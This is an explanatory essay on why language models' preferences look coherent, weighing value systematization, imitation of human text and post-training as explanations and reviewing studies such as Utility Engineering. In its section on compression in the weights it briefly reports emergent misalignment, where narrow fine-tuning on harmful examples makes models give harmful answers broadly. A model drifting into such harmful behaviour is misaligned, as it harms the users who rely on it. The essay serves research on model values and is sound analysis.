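# Why language models' preferences look coherent: reasoning about values or artifacts of training

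## What is measured when a model's preferences are called coherent

Preference coherence is the degree to which a language model's choices between outcomes fit a single consistent ranking. Researchers measure it by asking a model thousands of times which of two outcomes it would prefer, then checking whether one ordering of the outcomes accounts for the answers. Since early 2025, they have reported that more capable models tend to score higher. Researchers disagree about what the scores reflect. Some think models are acquiring values of their own. Others suspect that models reproduce the consistency of human writing, show the effects of the training that turns them into assistants, or have just become better at answering the question.

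Measured coherence is how closely a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes on the test a study uses. A system can score high on it without valuing anything. For example, if a simple program always picked the outcome that came first alphabetically, its choices would never contradict each other.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they train it on an enormous collection of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues documents and has had no training in acting as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model differs from an assistant, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completes the sentence with George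 W. Bush, then continues with text about John McCain, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to get from the first behavior to the second. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and developers train the language model toward answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model, adjusting the language model so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning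 on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Lambert notes that SFT adjusts the model token by token, whereas RLHF grades whole responses and also trains the model away from bad ones.

Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team took one base model at each size and post-trained it in separate directions. The Think models write a reasoning trace first, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and the team released saved copies of the model from each stage. The team also mixed some instruction examples and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so the line between a base model and an assistant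 is blurrier in practice than the definitions suggest.

### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

The vocabulary for coherence comes from decision theory. An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An agent violates transitivity if its preferences form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. No ranking can represent a cycle, because each drink would have to rank above itself.

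If preferences over a list of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can assign each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 describe the same preferences. A utility function can describe an agent's choices perfectly even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to the numbers.

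### How the main study works

Most of the current debate goes back to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues), which a group led by the Center for AI Safety released in February 2025. A longer version with more detail on the method appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concern the model directly ("You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), and others are public events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They then gave each model forced choices between pairs of these outcomes, labeled A and B, asking which it would prefer and telling it to reply with only the letter. This left no room for written reasoning, so any coherence the test measures comes from the model's immediate answers.

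A language model samples its output and may answer the same question differently the next time, so the researchers collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with the outcomes in one order and ten with the order reversed. If 16 of the 20 answers favor the kayak, the model's probability of choosing the kayak over that alternative is 0.8. Reversing the order keeps a bias toward one letter from looking like a preference for an outcome. A model that always replies "A" ends up at exactly 0.5, which the researchers read as indifference.

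Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so the study used 8,965 pairs per model, about 7% of the total. That still required about 179,000 answers per model. The researchers first estimated the ranking from a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500 and re-estimated the ranking after each batch. Most of the added pairs had outcomes that were close together on the current estimate and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

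The estimate comes from a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a bell-shaped range of utility instead of one fixed value. The range for outcome $x$ has a mean $m_x$, which says how high the outcome stands, and a variance $v_x$, which says how much its utility wobbles from one answer to the next. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the probability that a random draw from the range of $x$ lands above a random draw from the range of $y$:

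$$p_{xy} = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two means, scaled by how much the two utilities vary, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts $d$ into a probability. If the means are one unit apart and both variances equal 1, the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$, $d$ is about 0.71, and the predicted choice probability is about 0.76. Some later work, such as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), fixes every variance at 1 and estimates only the means.

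Adding a third outcome shows why this model's fit bears on coherence. Suppose A stands one unit above B and B one unit above C, with all variances at 1. The model predicts a probability of 0.76 for A over B and the same for B over C. Because A and C are two units apart, it must then predict about 0.92 for A over C. If the language model instead picks C over A most of the time, no placement of the three outcomes on one line will reproduce its choices. The full data impose many such constraints, since the model must fit 8,965 observed probabilities by estimating only 1,000 quantities (a mean and a variance for each outcome).

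Mazeika and colleagues tested the predictions on randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the estimation. They counted how often the predicted winner was the outcome the model chose more often. This test is somewhat forgiving, because a predicted probability of 55% counts as fully correct even if the model chose that outcome 95% of the time, and because random pairs include many easy ones, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact.

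### The results that need explaining

Mazeika and colleagues compared the scores with each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that was then a common test of capability. Three measures varied with MMLU accuracy. Decisiveness is how far the choice probabilities lie from 50-50, reported as average confidence, so a 90-10 split in either direction counts as 90%. Fit is the accuracy on the held-out pairs. The cycle rate is the chance that three outcomes drawn at random form a cycle. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same analysis on a simulated model that answers at random.

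| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness (average confidence) | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Cycle rate | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (logarithm of the rate) |

Random answers score above 50% on decisiveness because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. The cycle rates in the table are converted from the logarithms in the paper. Mazeika and colleagues write that the rate drops below 1% in the largest models, which fits poorly with the 2.5% for GPT-4o, a model at the top of their capability range. With either figure, the cycle rate still trends downward.

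Expected utility theory sets a stricter standard of coherence, under which an agent values a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities. The gap between the utility a model assigned to a gamble and that average shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also stayed strongly correlated under superficial changes, in which the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, rephrased the questions and relabeled the options.

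Random answers do not produce numbers like these, so the trend is not just a by-product of curve-fitting. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that value systems have emerged in the models in a meaningful sense. The alphabetical program is a reason for caution about that conclusion. It would beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, because the table records only whether choices follow some ordering, not where the ordering came from.

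Newer models show much the same trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model carry out, or at least begin, the task it had chosen. It replaced MMLU with a broader capability index because many current models score near the ceiling on MMLU. In one test, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with capability) and stronger preferences (0.51).

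Part of that trend comes from models that tend to favor an option because of where it appears on the page. When Wang and colleagues dropped the models with a strong tendency of this kind, the correlation for cycles on the Quora questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. On their other set, professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval, it shrank to −0.25 across 13 models, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for describing behavior, but explaining it requires separating cycles that come from always choosing the first option from those that come from conflicting values.

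How much coherence a study finds also depends on its test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite philosophers' common complaint that utility functions are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. On their stricter test, coherence did not rise with capability. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format of the question. One format was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*, another raised the penalty attached to an option until the model gave up the points it could earn, and a third asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, only 12.4% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was consistent across formats. The rest was specific to particular combinations of model, format and outcome.

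Hung used 15 outcomes, all about the treatment of AI systems (shutdown, loss of memory, leaving a distressing conversation), and models may well be less settled on that subject than on money or asteroids. Still, Mazeika and colleagues found stability across rewordings of one forced choice, which does not show that the same ranking would appear if someone asked in a different way.

### Why the trend cannot pick an explanation

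Mazeika and colleagues count 23 models in their main text and list 33 in the appendix, from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion. All the listed models are chat models that had been through post-training, so the comparison includes no base models.

The models with higher MMLU scores are also mostly larger, predict text better, and follow instructions more reliably. Many are newer, and their developers had more elaborate post-training methods available. MMLU itself requires a model to read some options and return the right letter, so a model that is bad at handling lettered options will tend to do badly on both axes of the graph, whatever its preferences are.

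Comparing models within one family controls for only some of the differences between them. The seven Qwen2.5 models on the list run from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and their developer presumably post-trained them in broadly similar ways. But the larger models still predict text and follow instructions better than the smaller ones, and they may also learn more from the same post-training. Any of these differences could explain a rise in coherence from the smallest model to the largest.

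Wang and colleagues' data have the same problem, and reasoning mode complicates them further. Their six least capable models all ran without reasoning, while their six most capable all ran with it, either always or when the model turned it on. Capability and reasoning mode are therefore partly confounded at the two ends of their scale. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a base-model comparison as a limitation, and say that without one they cannot test which preferences come from pre-training and which from the developer's later choices.

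The three measures are also not independent pieces of evidence. If a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but chooses the higher-ranked outcome only 55% of the time, then with 20 answers per pair, the lower-ranked outcome will get more than half the answers by chance in about a quarter of pairs. Some of these reversals will show up as cycles and failed predictions. If the same model chooses the higher-ranked outcome 95% of the time, the reversals almost disappear, and decisiveness, fit and the cycle rate all improve even though the ranking is unchanged.

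Failures to answer can have a similar effect. *Utility Engineering* does not specify how it treats replies that are neither "A" nor "B", but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses its procedure, counts each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option. Under that rule, a model that often gets the format wrong looks as if it is often indifferent, and its preferences will seem to become firmer once it learns to reply with a letter.

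Four explanations of the trend are compatible with all of this:

- Reasoning, during training or at the time of the answer, compresses many separate values into a few general principles, and choices that follow from a few principles contradict each other less.
- Human writing already contains a fairly coherent ordering of good and bad outcomes, and models that predict text better imitate that ordering more faithfully.
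- Post-training narrows the range of answers a model will give, so that it returns the same verdict nearly every time and a single ranking fits the verdicts easily.
- More capable models follow the question better, so that fewer misreadings, formatting failures and habits of picking one letter obscure whatever ordering is there.

These explanations can all be true at once, each contributing a different amount. Human text might supply most of the ordering, with post-training strengthening a 60% preference to 95% and better comprehension of the question removing stray errors. Their contributions could also differ between models or between outcomes. Almost any text a model learns from treats an asteroid impact as worse than a kayak, but few writers have compared a kayak with three hours spent on an infographic about the history of mathematics.

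## The case that reasoning compresses many values into a few

An agent that had reduced its values to a few general principles could rank outcomes even if nobody had compared them in writing. *Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how a mind might come to reduce its values in this way. Ngo wrote the post more than a year before *Utility Engineering* appeared, so he did not design his account to fit that study's results.

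### What systematization means

Ngo defines value systematization as a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The analogy is to science, where physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to explain most animal behavior as traits that had raised genetic fitness. In the comments on Ngo's post, a reader objected that general relativity is hardly simpler than Newton's theory. Ngo conceded that it is hard to say exactly how it is simpler, and suggested comparing it with Newtonian mechanics plus ad hoc adjustments for Mercury's orbit, which counts a theory's exceptions as part of its length.

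Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism. People who become utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. They then value honesty only as a way to make lives go better, and may start lying whenever a lie would help. In milder cases, someone may extend concern for family and friends to a much wider circle, or combine many separate objections to harming nature into an identity as an environmentalist. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces morality to five foundations. Many Westerners prioritize one of these, avoiding harm, and treat the other four as ways to serve it, so they condemn victimless acts that break taboos much less often than other people do.

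Ngo describes systematizing as a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals one already has. Utilitarianism is very simple, but it requires people to accept some conclusions that most find repugnant, so it appeals mainly to those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

### Why a capable model might do it

An assistant such as ChatGPT often has to decide which instructions to follow and how, which Ngo suggests thinking of as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness. Early in training, a model will probably pick up values closely tied to the behavior that earned reward. Several pressures could then simplify them. Neural network training favors simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency, for example with weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters as it trains. Ngo considers grokking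 the closest existing parallel to value systematization, which Ngo sums up as "grokking values". In grokking, a network that has stopped improving on its training data keeps training and then becomes much better at handling new cases.

How simple a value is for an agent also depends on what the agent already understands. Ngo points out that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. This dependence on understanding may be the strongest part of the case, because it suggests why coherence would rise with capability. A small model with a poor grasp of trust or welfare cannot reduce a dozen rules to a principle about either. A large model already uses those concepts to predict text, so it has little more to learn to represent the principle.

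Ngo calls the account speculative and describes forces that work against this compression. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, changes it in small steps, so values may shift only slowly. Human brains face tighter limits on size and data than neural networks do, so early human-level AI systems may have less need to simplify than people. Training can also make values narrower. A model that values acquiring resources may end up valuing just money if it then trains only in settings with no other resource.

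### Where the compression could happen

Compression could happen in a model's weights during training, in the reasoning it writes before a single answer, or through reinforcement learning that rewards such reasoning and builds the results into the weights.

For the weights, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the idea a precise form. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections for whatever it predicts badly. For a candidate model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the cost (leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate) is

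$$\text{cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its errors. With few examples, $L(p)$ makes up most of the total, so a short, crude model keeps the total lowest. As $N$ grows, the errors add up, and a longer, more accurate model does better. Image classifiers that the team trained on colored digits moved from simple cues to complex ones much as the formula predicts.

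This counts against part of Ngo's case, because capable models usually train on more data, and more data makes exceptions worth storing. A bias toward simplicity therefore does not by itself imply that larger models will have fewer principles. Ngo also relies on the common view that simple solutions generalize well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a gap in that view. Classical learning theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but newer accounts of neural networks rely on the simplicity of individual models, for which there is no comparable proof.

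The most relevant evidence from language models is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. We would expect this result if compression happens in the weights.

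*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a more local pattern. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation (an average correlation of −0.73). The paper also extracted the internal direction that distinguishes misaligned behavior in each fine-tuned model. In one base model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). If values generalize in the same way, training would leave a model with several rules of thumb, each covering only certain kinds of prompts, rather than a single principle.

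A model can also reduce many values to a few without any change to its weights, by writing down a principle and applying it before it answers. The content of this reasoning can affect how the model acts. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two models acted more in line with their own moral judgments after thinking about what was at stake than after a non-moral task of the same length. But the principle a model writes down may not determine its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' justifications by Kohlberg's stages, a psychological scale of moral reasoning, and found that the stage did not determine which action a model chose.

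Reinforcement learning could turn passing thoughts into lasting dispositions. Ngo suggests that a model rewarded for accurately describing its intentions before it acts may come to favor intentions that are quick to describe and justify, and that training would then reinforce this preference. A model might even steer the process deliberately by working out which new values would best unify its current ones. One reader asked whether that would require an extraordinary understanding of the model's own weights. Ngo replied that a person who decided to think about strawberries all day would probably end up with more strawberry-related values, without needing to know how the brain stores them.

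A test that switches reasoning on and off can detect only what the written reasoning adds. The weights are the same in both conditions, so any compression already in them affects both sets of answers and largely cancels out. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five models with thinking on and off, found shifts of at most five percentage points in which ethical framework the models said they were following. A difference that small could mean that the models' values were never compressed, or that training had already compressed them. A large difference would also be ambiguous, because reinforcement learning may have taught a model to look for principles only when it writes out its reasoning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to compare copies of a model saved before and after that stage.

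Written reasoning cannot explain the trend in *Utility Engineering*, because the models replied with a single letter. If systematization explains that trend, it must have happened during training.

### Three rules and one principle

Suppose an agent has three rules: do not lie, keep promises, and do not mislead by omission. It replaces them with the single principle of minimizing the harm people suffer from relying on false beliefs that it caused or left uncorrected. Each old rule forbids a common way of violating this principle. A lie creates a false belief, a misleading silence leaves one in place, and breaking a promise makes someone's expectation false after they have come to count on it.

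Much of the saving comes from dropping tie-breakers. Three rules can conflict in three pairs, and ten rules in 45, so an agent that wants a verdict every time must store tie-breakers as well as rules. Marty and colleagues' formula suggests how to weigh this saving against the old verdicts that the principle reverses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rule takes 10 units to state, each tie-breaker 5 and the principle 20. Three rules and their tie-breakers then take 45 units. Suppose also that the principle reverses 4 of every 100 old verdicts, and that recording each exception takes 5 units. An agent with 50 old verdicts to preserve needs 20 + 10 = 30 units under the principle, which is less than the rules take. With 500 verdicts it needs 20 + 100 = 120 and would do better to keep the rules. The break-even point is 125 verdicts. An agent that cares little for conservatism can skip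 the exceptions and use only 20 units, but it then loses the verdicts that the principle reverses.

Some of the reversed verdicts become more lenient. The rule against lying forbade lying about Saturday's plans to protect a surprise party, but the principle allows it because believing the lie doesn't harm the guest of honor. A promise that everyone else has forgotten no longer binds, because nobody is counting on it. Other verdicts become stricter. The old rules did not require the agent to correct mistakes it had no part in, but the principle requires it to warn a stranger who is about to board the wrong train.

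The rules can conflict. Suppose a colleague tells the agent in confidence about a job offer from another company. Their manager, who is about to put the colleague in charge of a year-long project, then asks the agent whether there is any reason not to. Keeping the promise means staying silent, but not misleading the manager by omission means speaking up. The rules don't settle what the agent should do unless there is a tie-breaker, and if promises always come first, the agent stays silent whatever the stakes.

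The agent applies the principle by comparing harms. If the colleague has not accepted the offer and could lose their current job once the news gets out, exposing them would probably do more damage than reassigning the project later, so the agent keeps quiet. If the colleague has signed a contract and is leaving on Friday, silence does more damage, so the agent speaks. Someone who knew the principle and the facts could predict both answers.

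The principle is short, but applying it takes work because the agent must estimate who will rely on what and how much they could lose. Ngo treats this as an open problem. Simpler values may need more complicated strategies, so it is unclear how much simpler the agent becomes overall.

### Why simplify at all?

One commenter asked Ngo why a conflict between values needs fixing, given that people constantly go with whichever impulse feels stronger at the time. One answer is that doing so can produce cycles. Imagine three outcomes that each involve some lying, some promise-breaking and some misleading silence, with severity rated from 1 to 3:

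| Outcome | Lie | Broken promise | Misleading silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that when an agent compares two outcomes, its strongest impulse comes from the rule on which they differ most. The agent then prefers Y to X because X contains the worse lie, Z to Y because Y contains the worse broken promise, and X to Z because Z contains the worse silence. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three outcomes fits them.

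However, an agent can avoid the cycle without adopting a single principle. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, proposed modeling a person with conflicting values as someone who maximizes their sum. An agent that added up the severities with fixed weights would never form a cycle, but it would still have three separate values. Ngo replied that this only moves the problem to the weights. Rules clash in a small share of cases, and in those cases the verdict is very sensitive to the exact weights. This gives an agent good reason to want something firmer than a set of weights. But a low cycle rate on its own is no evidence that many values have become few, because a weighted sum is also transitive.

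Ruthenis's main objection is that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake gains no reason to care about a simpler value W instead just by discovering that W would generate all three. At most, it would use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if it also valued systematizing, and strongly enough to override its other values. Ruthenis also doubts that the human examples apply to gradient descent, since people systematize mostly by doing moral philosophy.

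Ngo accepts that the account depends on some such drive and thinks most agents will have one, because they value simplicity or want well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. Ngo also argues that a broader idea changes the narrower ones beneath it. People once had a vague notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their environments, and Darwin's theory let them see that this notion had never been properly specified. Similarly, someone who values not lying may find that what counts as a lie was never well defined. Ruthenis replies that such cases involve correcting a faulty picture of the world or learning what one valued all along. Someone who already understands a friend accurately will not love the friend differently after learning how the friend's job affects society, unless some other value is at stake.

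Ruthenis's objection has more force against compression by reasoning than against compression in the weights. Gradient descent can favor a simpler solution without the model preferring one, but a model that compresses its values by reasoning has to prefer a tidy principle to its initial judgments. Reinforcement learning that rewarded tidy justifications could create that preference, but a general ability to reason would not.

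Another commenter distinguished explicit from implicit systematization. In the explicit kind, an agent states a principle and reasons from it. In the implicit kind, its judgment in conflicts becomes settled without any stated procedure. Someone torn between two rules may go by feel, and each decision then becomes part of how they understand the rules. The commenter compared this to chess, where experts' rules become finer and gain many exceptions as they improve. Such an expert could be highly consistent without having simplified anything. A different reader thought that current machine learning resembles this intuitive judgment more than deliberate theorizing, and suspected that many committed utilitarians have adopted the theory only verbally while the rest of their mind resists it. Ngo agreed that the intuitive process is closely related. But some people systematize far more than others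 of comparable intelligence, and Ngo thinks this difference may depend on abstract reasoning.

### What the account predicts

If models are systematizing their values, a few features, such as how much harm an outcome does and to how many people, should account for most of the differences between outcomes' mean utilities. The number of features needed for a given accuracy should also fall as models become more capable. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* cannot show whether models are doing this, because it could fit equally well whether the ranking came from one principle or from 500 unrelated preferences.

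If reasoning compresses a model's values into a few, its choices in new conflicts should also become predictable. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, we could fairly easily predict how they would value an unfamiliar outcome, but that human values seem too messy to reduce to this. A model that merely reproduced human values should therefore remain hard to predict in unfamiliar conflicts, unlike one that had systematized its values. The held-out test that Mazeika and colleagues used is too weak to distinguish the two, because it checks new pairs of outcomes whose utilities the researchers have already estimated. A stronger test would use outcomes left out of the fitting entirely.

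If reasoning compresses many values into a few, some earlier intuitions should give way, as the verdicts on the surprise party and the forgotten promise did, and the changes should fit the new principle. More decisive answers alone would not be enough evidence. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) examined the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more decisively than its other models and were less easily swayed by the wording, but they were no more utilitarian. They seem to have held an existing view more firmly rather than overruled an intuition. However, the test had little room to show a shift toward utilitarian answers, because the models without reasoning already gave mostly utilitarian ones.

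Finally, coherence should improve most where intuitions clash. When all three rules agree, the principle usually gives the same answer, so replacing the rules with it changes little. A fair comparison would use pairs on which the model starts out equally uncertain, because easy pairs leave little room for improvement under any explanation. If coherence rose just as much on uncertain pairs without a clash of values, a more general cause, such as fewer formatting errors, would be more likely. The gains might also be larger for moral questions than for matters of taste. Ngo observes that people have a strong urge to systematize their morality but rarely their preferences about food.

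## The case that models imitate coherent human text

A model could rank outcomes consistently without applying any values, because the people who wrote its training text agree on how to rank most outcomes. Nearly everyone would rather receive $500,000 than $10, and most people would rather become chief technology officer of Google than a fry cook at McDonald's. Mazeika and colleagues included all four outcomes in their study. A model that has learned to predict what people write will tend to answer such questions as people would, and its answers will fit one ranking because people's answers do.

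### How prediction produces a ranking

When a base model is given a question with two lettered options, it estimates how likely each letter is to come next in a document of that kind. To do this, it only needs to predict which option the writer would pick, without weighing the outcomes against each other. Ordinary text is full of hints about what people would pick, since they celebrate windfalls and dread disasters.

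Suppose the values people give each outcome follow a bell-shaped curve, and each person's values for different outcomes vary independently. Then the Thurstonian formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their models also gives the share of people who prefer one outcome to another, and the variance measures disagreement between people instead of variation in one model's answers. A model that answered each question by imitating a randomly chosen person would therefore fit the formula perfectly, even if it had no ranking of its own.

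Better prediction raises measured coherence by removing errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people prefer the first of two outcomes to the second, and that a weak model's estimates of such shares have a standard error of 20 percentage points. The weak model will get the majority's preference backwards about 31% of the time. A better model with a standard error of 5 points will do so about 2% of the time, so it will produce fewer preference cycles. If 95% of people agree, even the weak model will get the pair backwards about 1% of the time.

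People often contradict themselves, but a model that imitates them can still look consistent. If people rank outcomes in the same order, each might still pick the higher-ranked of two outcomes only 70% of the time. A model that copies them and is asked the same question 20 times has about a 95% chance of picking the higher-ranked outcome in more than half of its answers.

Decisiveness is harder to explain by imitation, unless the model always plays the same person, since one person can be much more decisive than a crowd. A model that imitates a crowd should be as divided as the crowd, but GPT-4o's average confidence was 90%, even though the options in many pairs ranked close together. It seems unlikely that nine in ten people would agree on whether a kayak is better than ten terabytes of cloud storage.

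### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog, argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because it can't predict text well otherwise. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which David gives Linda a lukewarm job reference because he secretly wants the job himself. To continue a story like that, a model has to keep track of what David wants. In this account, post-training then refines one character, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

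In a strict version of this idea, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Training raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. If $P(c)$ is the weight the base model gives to character $c$, then after training on questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$ the weight is

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

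Suppose a base model gives a helpful professional a weight of 5% and all other characters a combined 95%, and that the professional is three times as likely as the others to give each training answer. After five examples, the professional's weight is about 93%. This also raises the weight on the professional's other preferences, including those about kayaks and carbon taxes that no training example mentioned. The model's choices then come mostly from one character's ranking instead of a mixture of rankings that may conflict.

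Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong, but they cite several results that fit the general idea. In one, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The training seems to have changed which character the model was imitating, not just which bird names it used. Other researchers found an internal direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

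The account can also explain why coherence rises with capability. Marks and colleagues compare some of models' strange mistakes to a novelist's factual errors, which end up in the characters' dialogue. A small model may be imitating much the same character as a large one, but less accurately.

However, selecting one character makes a model coherent only if the character is coherent. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that the major AI companies other than Anthropic put essentially no effort into making the Assistant consistent. They wanted it to be cheerful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves like that. Conflicting demands can make even a single answer inconsistent. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologized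 and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

One of their own experiments is hard to explain if a post-trained model only predicts text. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability problem about dice) and one it dislikes (helping to poison a city's water supply). They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favored the task it liked, whereas its base model usually stayed near 50%.

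The Assistant's preferences should not affect a good predictor's guess about how a coin will land, especially in text that the user is supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. The base model's result does not show that it lacks a ranking, because 50% is the right prediction for a fair coin.

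### Why different models agree

If models get their rankings from human text, models from different companies should have similar rankings, since the companies train on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of 21 models pair by pair and found that more capable models resembled each other more. They also measured how much each model's utilities differed from those of the four models closest to it in MMLU accuracy. This difference shrank as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.98. They suggest that overlapping pre-training data causes the convergence, but they reject the idea that models are just repeating biases in that data. They argue that the utilities are too structured for that and appear to guide the models' choices.

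Shared data is a plausible cause, but utilities would also converge if the measurements became less noisy. Suppose two small models have the same underlying ranking, but only 40% of the variation in their measured utilities reflects it and the rest is independent noise. Their measured utilities will correlate at 0.4. If the ranking instead accounts for 90% of the variation in two large models, their measured utilities will correlate at 0.9, even though the underlying agreement is perfect in both cases. Post-training could also be responsible, because the developers of these chat models mostly aimed for the same kind of polite, helpful assistant.

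It would be more telling if models copied human habits that make choices less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found a possible case when they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. An agent that discounts the future exponentially reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, so its preference between two dated rewards never flips just because time passes. People tend to discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop at first and a shallower one later. One such curve values an amount $A$ after $t$ months at

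$$V = \frac{A}{1 + 0.2t}$$

Someone with this curve takes $1,000 today over $1,100 in a month, because the later sum feels like only $917. But the same person prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because those feel like $306 and $294. After a year, the person faces the first choice again and switches to the $1,000.

More capable models tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better (a correlation of −0.58 between MMLU accuracy and the error of the fit), while the exponential fit showed almost no trend (0.09). We would expect this if better models were imitating people more closely. If they were instead reasoning their way to preferences that are consistent over time, the exponential fit should have improved. The imitation may not come from pre-training, though, because human raters could also have passed on hyperbolic discounting during post-training.

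### Several rankings in one network

Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B play US politicians. They put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question and fitted separate utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of the Democratic Party, correlated at 0.98. Those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13, the lowest of any pair. The real politicians might have answered differently.

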